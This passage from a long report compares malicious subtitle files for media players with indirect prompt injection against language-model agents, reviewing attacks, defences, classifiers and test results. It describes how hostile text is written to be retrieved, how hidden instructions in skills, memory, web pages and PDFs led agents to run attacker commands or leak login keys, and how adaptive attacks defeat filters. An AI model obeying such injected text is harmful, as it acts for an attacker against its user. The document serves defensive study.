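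Language models also favour some sources over others. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models nearly 5,000 requests for products, accommodation and academic papers. It compared items from different websites that met the same requirements. Every model preferred some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which.

Sometimes the item from a preferred site met one fewer requirement than the item from an avoided site. When a model chose only one of the two, it typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the worse item came from an avoided site instead, the model chose it only 2% of the time. Models also chose the same item more often when the researchers gave it a preferred site's address, so the site's name had its own effect.

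Training can produce such a preference. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products from shops with invented names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even when the two products were equally good.

Models also favor some sources over others when facts conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models contradictory facts from invented sources. Overall, the models preferred governments, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. But repeating what a less credible source had said could reverse this preference.

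Other signs of a source's reputation are unreliable too. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents tended to cite pages from websites more prominent than those in their search results overall. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models often judged a source's prestige differently depending on whether they saw its age in years or its founding date. An impostor could exploit such inconsistencies.

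These experiments measured which information models used, not whether models would obey instructions from a preferred site. They show that the source of information can influence a model's choice more than the content does. Popcorn Time's developers wrote the reliance on OpenSubtitles into the program, where anyone could see it and the developers could change it. A model can develop a preference for a website during training without anyone having chosen it, so its developer may not know about the preference until somebody measures it.

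### Rank in a search

Popcorn Time used the subtitle file that OpenSubtitles recommended for a film, so a top rank was enough to deliver a file to the viewer. Herscovici and Gull checked the scores of subtitles for several popular films, including *Inception* and *Frozen*. The highest score they saw was 14 and the average was about 10, while their own upload scored 15.

Uploaders could control signals that raised a file's rank. Herscovici and Gull concluded that they could make a player load their file for any film, though they published a listing for only one. Viewers who chose subtitles by hand were also at risk if they relied on the ranking. A high rank suggested that a file would suit the film, but players also treated highly ranked files as safe, and viewers did so without realising it.

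Like a malicious subtitle file, hostile text must rank highly to reach a language model that gets its documents from a search. Many systems use an embedding model, which turns the question and each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The system then retrieves the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's.

Most earlier tests of indirect prompt injection did not make the hostile text compete with other documents to be retrieved. For example, researchers would put the hostile text in the latest email and then ask the assistant about the latest email. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search would find such text. They used 11 public collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions for each. For each question, they added one hostile text and checked whether it was among the first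 five results.

Ordinary hostile text never reached the top five in any collection. Text the researchers designed for retrieval reached it nearly every time in most collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the harder ones. Retrieval was harder when the text competed with many genuine documents that closely matched the question. The size of the collection made no visible difference.

An attacker who leaves a stock phrase on an unrelated page will probably never reach a model through this kind of search, while one who prepares text for a particular question might. But text designed for one embedding model often worked less well with another, and in one pairing it was retrieved only 10% of the time. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search, or that rank the results again before using them.

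Text does not have to outrank anything when the user chooses it. In Rehberger's test, the user had named the video that supplied the transcript, and Bing Chat could read whatever page was open in the browser.

Ranking first also matters less in indirect prompt injection. Popcorn Time loaded only one subtitle file, so an attacker's file had to be the top result. A model may read five or ten documents, and a malicious one can affect the answer from any position among them.

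*The Synthetic Web* (2026) hypothesized that agents rely too heavily on the top search result, but said this needed testing. Later experiments count against it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), research agents adopted a false conclusion in 66.2% of their reports when false documents supporting it were at the front of the search results, 65.5% when they were spread through the list and 64.5% when they were at the back. For models, then, rank matters mainly because it determines what gets into the context window.

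### Screening pages before the model reads them

A system can also check pages after the search finds them but before the model sees them. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a screen that scores each page's risk from three measures: its relevance to the question (r), signs that someone has manipulated it to rank highly (a), and the likelihood that it contains instructions (i). The score also uses the products ar and ir, so a page's relevance can raise or lower the weight of the other two measures.

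The screen checks the first 100 search results in order and withholds any page that scores above a fixed threshold. It stops when the model has ten pages or the results run out. The researchers set the threshold using separate data, aiming to withhold no more than 0.5% of clean pages.

The test of the screen used a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. It paired 300 questions with four types of hostile page, giving 1,200 cases for each of three search methods.

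| Search method | Hostile page reached the model, no screen | Hostile page reached the model, with screen | Clean pages withheld by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% |
| Latent semantic analysis, which uses patterns in how words occur together | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% |
| A combination of the two | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% |

The screen reduced exposure by 83% to 84% and barely affected the ranking of clean pages. A version that looked only for instructions was much less effective, letting the hostile page through in about 42% of cases. A version that looked only for signs of manipulation stopped about as many hostile pages as the screen's full score, but did far more damage to ordinary search results. These comparisons are rough because the versions were not set to withhold the same share of clean pages.

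The test's main weakness is that its attackers did not adapt. Zhou and colleagues fixed the hostile pages in advance, and the screen was developed on examples of all four types, though with different questions and categories of instruction. An attacker who knew about the screen could look for a type of page it had not learned to recognise. Even among the fixed pages, the screen missed half of those whose instructions closely resembled ordinary questions.

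It is also unclear how many attacks the screen would prevent. The researchers gave 104 of the cases to two small language models and found no confirmed case in which either model obeyed the hostile page, even without the screen. They could therefore measure a fall in exposure but not in successful attacks. Roughly one in seven hostile pages still reached the model, and these remain a concern because a hostile page can be effective from any position in the results.

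### Injections from sources that a policy trusts

Some systems limit what a model can do with text from untrusted sources. The protection this gives depends on which sources the system's policy counts as trusted, and whether an attacker can write to them.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections by nine properties, one of which is the trust status the system gives the source. If a company trusts email from its own staff but not from outside, an attacker within the company could send the same hostile message as an outsider and avoid the restrictions on outside email. The paper points out that a trusted label neither guarantees that content is harmless nor authorises every instruction in it.

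One of the paper's six documented cases involves a skill, a package of instructions that a user installs so an agent can do a particular task. Someone added invisible instructions to a legitimate skill from a collection curated by OpenAI. When a user invoked the altered skill in Claude, the hidden text directed the model to run a command of the attacker's choice. The user trusted the skill and could not see the added text by reading it normally.

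An attacker can also move content from an untrusted source into a trusted one. In another of the six cases, a document about Albert Einstein led Microsoft 365 Copilot to save a hostile rule in its memory, which influenced later conversations. A saved rule can return to the context window as trusted guidance, even after the user has deleted the untrusted document.

*Bad Memory* (2026) explains that this works because agents treat the instructions in their memory and configuration files as if the user had written them. That is reasonable when users write these files themselves, but many people now copy configurations others have shared online. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tested whether outside content could enter a personal agent's memory without the user noticing. This happened to some extent with every model and agent framework tested. Warnings to the model, memory filters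 and labels on outside content made it less common but did not prevent it.

Kodi had a similar problem in 2017 once a malicious archive had replaced its subtitle add-on. The attacker's code was already among Kodi's own files, so checking where the next subtitle file came from would not have helped.

Agents that work in teams can pass on trust in the same way. In one test in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a single hostile email led a team of GPT-4o (2024) agents to send out private login keys in up to 80% of runs. A single agent using the same model ran the attacker's code in only 2% to 4% of runs. The researchers suggest that the agent that ran code accepted it from a teammate without having seen the email or the user's request.

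*Trident* lets an administrator declare a whole source trusted, such as the user's own calendar or an internal directory, if no attacker can write to it. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders would not qualify. The system's security guarantees assume these declarations are correct. It cannot change a source's status while running. This stops a hostile document from getting itself marked as trusted, but it also means the system would not detect if a trusted source later became open to attackers.

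Chang, Nikolić and colleagues reviewed nine sets of tests and credit only one with focusing on hostile content that reaches trusted sources. Two widely used sets do not specify whether their sources are trusted, so a good result on them is weak evidence of how a defence would handle a hostile message from a colleague.

### A player only has to draw the text

In both cases, developers and users made much the same assumption about where content appeared and how highly it ranked. They treated a website's reputation and a high position in its search results, which are signs that content will be useful, as signs that it was also safe. But a stranger could post content on a reputable website or influence how it ranked.

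The cases differ in how much a developer gives up by trusting no content. A player can treat every caption as hostile, whatever its source, and still display its text. Popcorn Time's developers said in 2017 that they would do roughly this.

Retrieved text is useful only if the model lets it affect the answer. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues note that untrusted sources may hold information the task requires, so blocking their influence entirely can leave the task undone. They imagine a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. The instruction is just part of the content if the user wants a summary, but sending the report is part of the task if the user has told the agent to follow the document.

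Retrieved text can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 13 models were asked for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers replaced some search results with pages designed to promote a particular product or service, and counted how often the models recommended it.

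| What the attacker changed | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% |
| A false claim in the search summary but not on the page | 1.2% |
| Hidden false claims, with no instructions | 2.4% |
| A page that appeared to come from an authoritative institution | 14.2% |
| Several pages that appeared to agree independently | 24.8% |
| An apparently authoritative page and others that cited it | 37.2% |

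The hidden instructions almost never worked, but false evidence often did. Only the instructions count as prompt injection in the strict sense. The false evidence is harder to exclude because it resembles the information the user wanted the model to find. Adding more seemingly independent sources made the attack more effective, while changing the pages' ranking made no significant difference.

A model may accept a false claim during a task even if it can recognise the claim as false when asked to check it. Zhu and colleagues used only false documents that five models had all identified as misleading, then used three of those models as research agents. Across all the systems in the study, adding one such document raised the share of reports that adopted its conclusion from zero to 54.7%. Telling the agents to verify their evidence, or having another agent check the finished report, reduced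 that share, but not to zero.

Ordinary search results can have a similar effect without an attacker. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's answers with and without access to Google Search. Searching often made the agent more likely to endorse risky medical treatments, in many cases because it had found unreliable pages such as personal blogs.

A more suspicious model can also reject genuine products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not recommend the attacker's product in any of Chen and colleagues' main tests. But in a separate test, it also rejected OpenClaw, a genuine framework for building agents, in 8 out of 10 cases with unaltered search results.

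## Whether scanning can find hostile content

Antivirus software checks files before anyone opens them, so in principle it could have stopped a hostile subtitle file from reaching a vulnerable player. In Check Point's notice of May 2017, Herscovici and Gull claimed that antivirus software would let such a file through. They wrote that antivirus programs and other security products vetted subtitles "without trying to assess their real nature".

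The claim is plausible because antivirus programs rely heavily on comparing files with known malware, and no hostile subtitle file was known in early 2017. However, the notice reports no test of any antivirus product, and its publisher sold its own protection.

### Signatures for the 2017 flaws

The notice listed four attack signatures, one for each player. A signature describes the traces of a particular attack, and a security product searches files or network traffic for them. On 19 June, Check Point (2017) published another signature for VLC's most serious flaw, the overflow in how it handles JACOsub commands.

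VideoLAN had announced version 2.2.5.1, which contained its main fix for that flaw, more than five weeks earlier. The signature, which nobody could have written before the flaw was found, mainly helped people who had not updated, and only if their network used Check Point's equipment.

Researchers who know about a subtitle flaw can say exactly what a scanner should look for. VLC failed on certain malformed commands, so a scanner could search for those commands without understanding the dialogue. For Kodi, it could look for archives with paths that led outside the expected folder. For Stremio, it could look for pictures and links, which are unusual in captions.

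The detection gap is the difference between what a security check examines and what can do harm. For the four media players, the gap existed mostly because nobody knew about the flaws, and it narrowed once someone found them.

### A 2025 film download with malware among its subtitles

A subtitle file can also carry an attack that doesn't involve a media player. Bitdefender's *Fake Leonardo DiCaprio Movie Torrent Drops Agent Tesla Through Layered PowerShell Chain* describes a 2025 download disguised as the film *One Battle After Another*. Its subtitle file contained malicious script among real subtitles. The download also included a shortcut that seemed to start the film. Opening it ran the script, which eventually started Agent Tesla, a program criminals use to control Windows computers remotely.

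The attack depended on the user opening the shortcut and did not exploit a player. Someone who only loaded the subtitles into VLC would probably have seen a few lines of gibberish at worst. The subtitle file was used to hide hostile content, and a scanner could not judge how dangerous the file was without considering what else in the download would read it.

Bitdefender began investigating after it noticed a spike in detections connected with the download, so its software was already recognising some part of the attack. The company says its customers "would have been protected from the start", but it does not say whether its software detected the subtitle file or a later stage of the attack. It could not estimate the number of victims, though thousands of people were sharing or downloading the files.

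An attack through a subtitle file eventually has to run a program, which antivirus software may detect even if it misses the subtitles. An assistant that forwards an email because of hidden text runs no unfamiliar program, so antivirus software has nothing similar to detect.

### Lists of suspicious phrases

The simplest way to screen text for a language model is a block list, which rejects any text containing a phrase typical of injections. An attacker can get past it by rewording the phrase. Khodayari and colleagues tried to anticipate this in their survey of the web by swapping other verbs, objects and roles into known phrases, but an attacker can make the same substitutions with less effort. A sentence with four parts and ten possible wordings for each has 10,000 versions, and the attacker can also switch languages or rephrase the command as a polite suggestion.

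A list also catches a lot of harmless text. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed fewer than half of their 27,860 matches in Common Crawl as injections. The rest included tutorials, news articles and documentation about prompt injection. Google's own search of the archive also matched harmless text, and Google acknowledged that it might have missed uncommon wordings.

### Classifiers and false alarms

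A trained classifier replaces the list with a model, often a small one, that has learned from examples of hostile and harmless text. The model can recognise a rewording that resembles its examples. It gives each new text a score, and the system blocks texts that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

When attacks are rare, most of a filter's warnings can be false. Suppose one page in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 95% of hostile pages but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million pages, it would catch 95 of the 100 hostile ones and miss 5. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless pages, so over 99% of its warnings would be false.

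More generally, let p be the share of pages that are hostile, c the share of hostile pages the filter catches, and f the share of harmless pages it flags. The share of warnings that are genuine is then pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). With c at 95% and f at 1%, the result depends heavily on p:

| Hostile pages per million | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
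| 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 7.6 | 0.4 | about 10,000 | 0.08% |

The last row uses Khodayari and colleagues' minimum figure for injections of all kinds on the public web. The inbox of a company under attack might be closer to the first row.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. A search tool can drop one result in ten with little loss, but an agent that stops at every warning will rarely finish a long task. If each harmless page has an independent 1% chance of triggering the filter, an agent that reads 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

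A working system shows a similar pattern. For *BrowseSafe++*, a study from the search company Perplexity and Purdue University, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected pages that a browser agent had read over a year. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them. The researchers added about 550,000 pages that matched suspicious phrases, removed duplicates, and had three models vote twice on each page. Only 58,036 pages got at least four of the six votes, the threshold for counting as an injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of them, about nine in ten of its warnings would have been false by this standard.

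### How well classifiers do in tests

Published scores are a poor guide to which classifier will work. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen classifiers on the kind of text an agent's tools return, such as calendar entries and payment records. To get text that was certainly harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model or an attack. The hostile versions had instructions inserted into the same data. Liu also used BIPIA, an older set of emails, tables and programming questions with inserted instructions.

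| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at the default threshold | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

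For the three columns of attacks, Liu set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless text in that test. PIGuard was the best of the fifteen classifiers on BIPIA and nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its training data contained 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA, which largely explains its score there. At its default threshold, it labelled a message confirming a password change as an attack with full confidence, and its false alarms would have stopped about 60% of the AgentDojo tasks.

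Horizon-Labs, which led on both sets of agent tasks, had trained on text laid out like an agent's tool results. Liu concludes that a classifier works on text whose form resembles its training data, and that training on the same attack in another form helps little. The figures overstate the classifiers' performance, because Liu chose the thresholds using the test's own harmless text and the attacks were fixed in advance.

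*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examines false alarms more closely. Shire and Kim used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of warnings that are genuine. One classifier scored above 0.98 on text like its training data, yet it flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on the three classifiers they had trained, and no classifier reached an F1 score of 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of those prompts.

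The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the false-alarm rate of a third is not an estimate for everyday use. It does suggest that a security team asking an assistant to summarise reports about prompt injection would get far more false alarms than a user looking up recipes.

Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar lookalikes, but many remained on prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on prompts from those collections would have helped.

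The newest large test, from *BrowseSafe++*, contains 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether an injection is present. A classifier therefore cannot score well just by learning which topics or layouts attackers favour. Most of the injections came from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026.

On pages in HTML form, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the injections and flagged 14% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4%. BrowseSafe-Guard, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task, caught about 98% and flagged 1.35%. It cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models.

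The small model's result is impressive, but the model was trained on other pairs from the same collection, and Liu's findings give reason to expect worse results outside that collection. The live injections in the collection are also limited to those that a classifier or phrase search had flagged and a majority of the models' votes had confirmed, so the test excludes any injection that none of these tools could recognise.

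Recognising an injection does not always stop a model from following it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks using them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when classifying it. This is a reason to run the check as a separate step that can withhold the page from the model.

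### Marking untrusted text

Another defence lets every document through but tries to show the model which text not to obey. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The first puts a symbol before and after the document. The second inserts a special character between all its words, and the third converts the document into a code such as base64, which capable models can read. In each case, the researchers used the system prompt to explain the marking and tell the model to ignore instructions in the marked text.

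With GPT-3.5 Turbo, putting symbols at the start and end of the text roughly halved the attacks' success rate. Marking every gap between words reduced the rate from about 50% to 3.1% when the model was summarising documents, and encoding the text reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at its ordinary work, though GPT-4 still performed well.

The test used 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple attack, meant to make the model reply with a single keyword. Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learned about the start and end symbols could easily get around them.

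A more recent method is to show the model an image of the document. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same documents as text and as page images. When reading images, every model was less likely to obey an instruction to add something to its answer. GPT-5-nano's rate fell from 78% to zero, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell only from 94% to 47%. Qwen3-VL-8B rarely added text when reading images, but it still obeyed instructions to replace its whole answer 78% of the time.

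These models could often read the instruction in the image and identify it as a command without carrying it out, so poor legibility does not fully explain the protection. When the attacker could try up to eight wordings, Qwen and Gemini lost most of that protection in two of the three kinds of attack, while GPT-5-nano kept it.

### Results under adaptive attack

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Most published tests of filters, including the test of the *SearchInject* screen for search results, use attacks that do not adjust to the defence.

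*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking with adaptive attacks. The reported attack success rate had been near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the 12 were filters. Three of these let through over 90% of the attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Against Microsoft's marking method, the success rate rose from about 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones.

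These tests assumed a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power, which most scammers do not have. The results therefore show what a filter cannot guarantee, but they are weaker evidence of how many everyday attacks it would stop. Nasr and colleagues still call filters "useful—but limited", because they are easy to install and they block some unsophisticated attacks. The copied injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web are unsophisticated.

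Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested injections from live websites on seven agents, with 1,024 tasks per agent. Unchanged, the injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After up to 64 attempts with revisions, they succeeded in 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

Attacks succeeded less often when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, rather than just give a false answer. Claude Sonnet 5 made such a change in 8% of those tasks. An attacker who can post only one version of a page, and never learns what effect it had, would also succeed less often than these figures suggest.

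### Text that people cannot see

Scanning for hidden content looks promising. Most of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were hidden from readers, and people also hide injections in documents. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports on a court document with hidden text that instructed AI systems to take the filer's side.

Two small demonstrations from 2026 show how such text reaches a model. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes building a fake council page about bin collections and hiding six instructions in it. The text-extraction software dropped two of them. It ignored the styling that hid the other four from people, so they reached the model looking just like the collection days and prices.

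Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, once through an agent that could write files and send email. The system answered correctly each time, listed the four instructions as untrusted and obeyed none of them. Saxton was pleased but does not rely on this, because the next page will have different wording and Saxton does not count a model's own refusal as a security control.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. The file's text layer, which software reads but people do not see, also contained a sixth question and several instructions aimed at AI systems. Neither assistant visibly followed those instructions, but both solved the sixth question and noted that it was missing from the printed page. Codex also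 wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions.

Howard ran each version of the quiz only once per assistant, so the result can't establish a failure rate. But it shows that an assistant can notice something odd, reject the obvious attacks and still let a stranger add to its work. A phrase list would probably not have flagged an algebra problem in an algebra quiz.

A scanner could compare the text a page displays with the text a program extracts from it, and flag any difference. Like a signature for a media player, this check would examine the file's structure, and it would have exposed both Saxton's instructions and Howard's extra question. But many legitimate pages contain text they don't display. Websites include descriptions of pictures for blind visitors, and scanned documents carry a text layer so that people can search them. An attacker can also leave the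 instructions visible and count on nobody reading to the end.

### An injection can be ordinary prose

Researchers sometimes disagree about what a filter should have caught. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined why classifiers missed so many of BIPIA's attacks and found that many were harmless requests, such as recommending a book or translating a reply. Such a request counts as an attack only because it came from a document and the user never asked for it, so a classifier that gives it a low score is arguably right about the text itself.

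Hines and colleagues point out that a model may also follow instructions that someone wrote in good faith for human readers, in which case there is no attacker to detect.

A filter can do better if it has the user's request. Liu gave two general models the request along with each tool result, and asked them whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something else. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the models caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on agents, fewer than the best classifiers did, and no more than 15% of the attacks in BIPIA. Comparing a document with a request is also harder when the request is vague. If a user tells an agent to deal with the morning's email, almost any instruction in an email might be part of the job.

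The malformed JACOsub command had no such ambiguity. It was invalid whoever supplied the file, and no film's subtitles needed it, so a scanner could block it with almost no effect on legitimate use. If harmless files never contain the exact pattern a scanner looks for, it also raises no false alarms, however rare hostile files are.

Scanning a language model's replies can be precise when the developer knows exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for protecting secrets, using more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check the model's replies before they reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A developer can give such a check the exact password to look for, but no fixed string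 identifies a forwarded invoice that the user never wanted to send.

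## Whether the fault can be repaired

The 2017 patches stopped Check Point's attacks on any player that had them. A program that checks a caption's length before copying it will prevent the same overflow every time, whoever wrote the file. But new faults have kept appearing in subtitle code, some very similar to the old ones, so fixing individual flaws has not eliminated this class of fault.

Developers of language models can't make such an exact correction, because no single line of code decides whether a model follows instructions in a document. They can train a model to give retrieved text less authority, or change how the network represents that text. Training has made injections much less likely to work, though how much less depends on the test.

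### New faults in subtitle code

VideoLAN's December 2025 bulletin, *Multiple vulnerabilities fixed in VLC media player*, credits outside testers with finding 16 groups of faults in version 3.0.21 and earlier. Seven are in code for captions or subtitles, including one in the reader for plain SRT, the simplest of the common formats, and another in the reader for WebVTT. Three of the seven let a file write outside the memory set aside for it, as VLC's worst flaw did in 2017.

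VideoLAN expected these faults to only crash the player in most cases. It could not rule out an attacker combining several of them to leak information or run code, but it had seen nobody do so. The bulletin's only CVE number belongs to a fault in a streaming protocol, so anyone who measured the safety of subtitle code by counting CVE entries would miss all seven subtitle faults.

GStreamer, a framework that many Linux programs use to play media, fixed three subtitle problems in early 2026. Its *Security Advisory 2026-0007* (2026) concerns out-of-bounds memory reads and writes in the decoder for DVB, the format of European digital television. In April, *Security Advisory 2026-0019* (2026) described a crash in the reader for MicroDVD files, which advanced through a caption without checking for a closing bracket.

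The third problem was a slow search, not a memory error. Each time a line doubled in length, GStreamer's reader for SRT and WebVTT took four times as long to search it for patterns. According to GStreamer's *Security Advisory 2026-0023* (2026), a line of about a thousand characters could keep the program busy for more than 30 seconds.

The most serious of the recent flaws is in FFmpeg, a media library that many players and online services use. *CVE-2026-64830*, an entry from AISLE, the security company that found the flaw, describes an overflow in the reader for VobSub, a format for subtitles copied from DVDs. The reader stored its list of subtitle tracks in a fixed-size space and did not check whether a file declared more tracks than would fit. An attacker might be able to run code in any program that used this reader.

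The flaw affects FFmpeg from version 2.1, released in 2013, to version 8.1.2. It was already there when Herscovici and Gull drew attention to subtitles, and it remained for years afterwards. AISLE lists its severity as 8.8, one point above VLC's worst flaw of 2017. The potential harm to the victim is the same, and the extra point reflects an assumption that the hostile file arrives over a network.

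Jellyfin, a program for running a private streaming service, had a fault closer to Kodi's, also scored 8.8. When converting subtitles, it put the subtitle file's name into an FFmpeg command without making sure the name could not alter the command. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48793* (2026) says that someone able to place a file in the media library could use this to write files on the server and obtain information from it.

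| Program and affected versions | Code at fault | Class of fault | Would a memory-safe language have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLC 3.0.21 and earlier | Seven caption and subtitle readers | Reads and writes outside memory; unlimited recursion in one reader | Mostly |
| GStreamer before 1.28.1 | DVB decoder | Reads and writes outside memory | Yes |
| GStreamer before 1.28.2 | MicroDVD reader | Use of an empty memory address | Largely, though the program might still stop with an error |
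| GStreamer before 1.28.2 | SRT and WebVTT reader | Very slow search | No |
| FFmpeg 2.1 to 8.1.2 | VobSub reader | Write outside memory | Yes |
| Jellyfin before 10.11.10 | Subtitle conversion | File name able to alter a command | No |

### What makes these faults rarer

Check Point's researchers tested VLC by fuzzing, which means running a program on altered files. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service now does this continuously for many open-source programs, and VideoLAN credits it with half of the 16 entries in the December bulletin, including those for SRT and WebVTT.

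A fuzzer tests only the code that its files reach, so a week with no new findings does not prove that no faults remain. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and AISLE, not OSS-Fuzz, reported all three of the VLC subtitle faults that allowed writing outside allocated memory. Fuzzing also works best on faults that cause an obvious failure, such as a crash. Popcorn Time would have run a script in a caption without crashing, and a fuzzer would have needed a separate rule to detect that.

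Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java deal with the cause more directly, by tracking how much room each piece of data has and blocking any access beyond it. A malformed VobSub file might still stop the player, but it could not overwrite other data. But rewriting a large program is expensive, and these languages don't prevent other kinds of faults. For example, Jellyfin's subtitle code is in C#, which is normally memory-safe, and a file name could still change its commands.

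Programs written in older languages rely on several partial defences. Pant and colleagues trace the history of these defences as a guide to what may happen with prompt injection. In 1998, StackGuard placed a known value next to important data so that a program could detect an overflow before using that data. Operating systems began to load programs at unpredictable addresses, which makes it harder for an attacker to know which address to target. From 2003, AMD's processors could block code from running in memory meant for data.

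Attackers found a way around each of these defences. If a processor would not run the attacker's own code, they could string together pieces of code already in the program. If the addresses were unpredictable, they looked for a second flaw that revealed them. Together, the defences still made attacks much harder. Pant and colleagues estimate that it took about three decades after the problem was discovered to develop a mature set of defences. VideoLAN's bulletin cites two of these defences as reasons the new faults are unlikely to let anyone run code, but adds that attackers may get past both.

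Supporting fewer formats would remove some of the risky code. Herscovici and Gull blamed the number of subtitle formats for the 2017 flaws, and the recent faults give them some support. Three of VLC's seven are in readers for 1990s video discs, and VobSub and MicroDVD also date from the era of discs. Dropping these formats would affect only the few people who still have such files. It would be a partial fix at best, since VLC also had faults in its handling of SRT, WebVTT and the captions of American digital television.

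Developers could also share one well-tested reader for each subtitle format, which Herscovici and Gull found they seldom did. A mistake in a shared reader exposes every program that uses it, as happened with FFmpeg's VobSub reader, but one correction can then fix the problem for all of them.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, and the user's rank above anything in a web page or tool result. They train the model on many examples in which lower-ranking text conflicts with higher-ranking text, and it learns to answer as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent.

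This works very well when a user tries to override a developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, reports that the model withstood 99.99% of such attempts. Its result for indirect injection was slightly lower, at 99.79%, and the gap is wider for some of OpenAI's other models.

Ranking instructions by source is most useful when two instructions contradict each other, but an effective injection may not contradict any other instruction. For example, the extra algebra question in Howard's quiz was compatible with the request to solve the quiz. Ranking a document below the user does not establish whether the user would want the model to comply with the document's instructions.

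Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the hierarchy as one of several defences that apply when a model reads its prompt, along with cleaning the input and checking the output. They warn that defences aimed at single points "rarely compose", meaning a developer can't assume that several partial defences will together make a sound one.

### StruQ and SecAlign

Sizhe Chen and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced StruQ in 2024, basing it on parameterised queries. The developer sends the instruction and the data to the system separately. Ordinary software joins them with reserved separators and deletes anything in the data that looks like a separator. An attacker therefore can't use a fake separator in a document to make the data appear to end and a new instruction begin.

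Separators alone would not stop a model from following instructions in the data, so the researchers also trained it. Some training examples had an extra instruction inside the data, and the correct answer was always the answer to the real instruction. On a small Llama model, StruQ stopped nearly all simple handwritten attacks. For attacks that another language model repeatedly revised, it cut the success rate from 97% to 9%. When the attacker could inspect the model's internal numbers and calculate which characters to add, the success rate fell only from 97% to 58%.

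SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers and colleagues at Meta, shows the model two answers for each injected document, one to the user's instruction and one to the attacker's, and trains it to prefer the first. This teaches the model what to avoid as well as what to write, while StruQ teaches only what to write. The researchers reported that attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, even when they were much more sophisticated than those in the training data.

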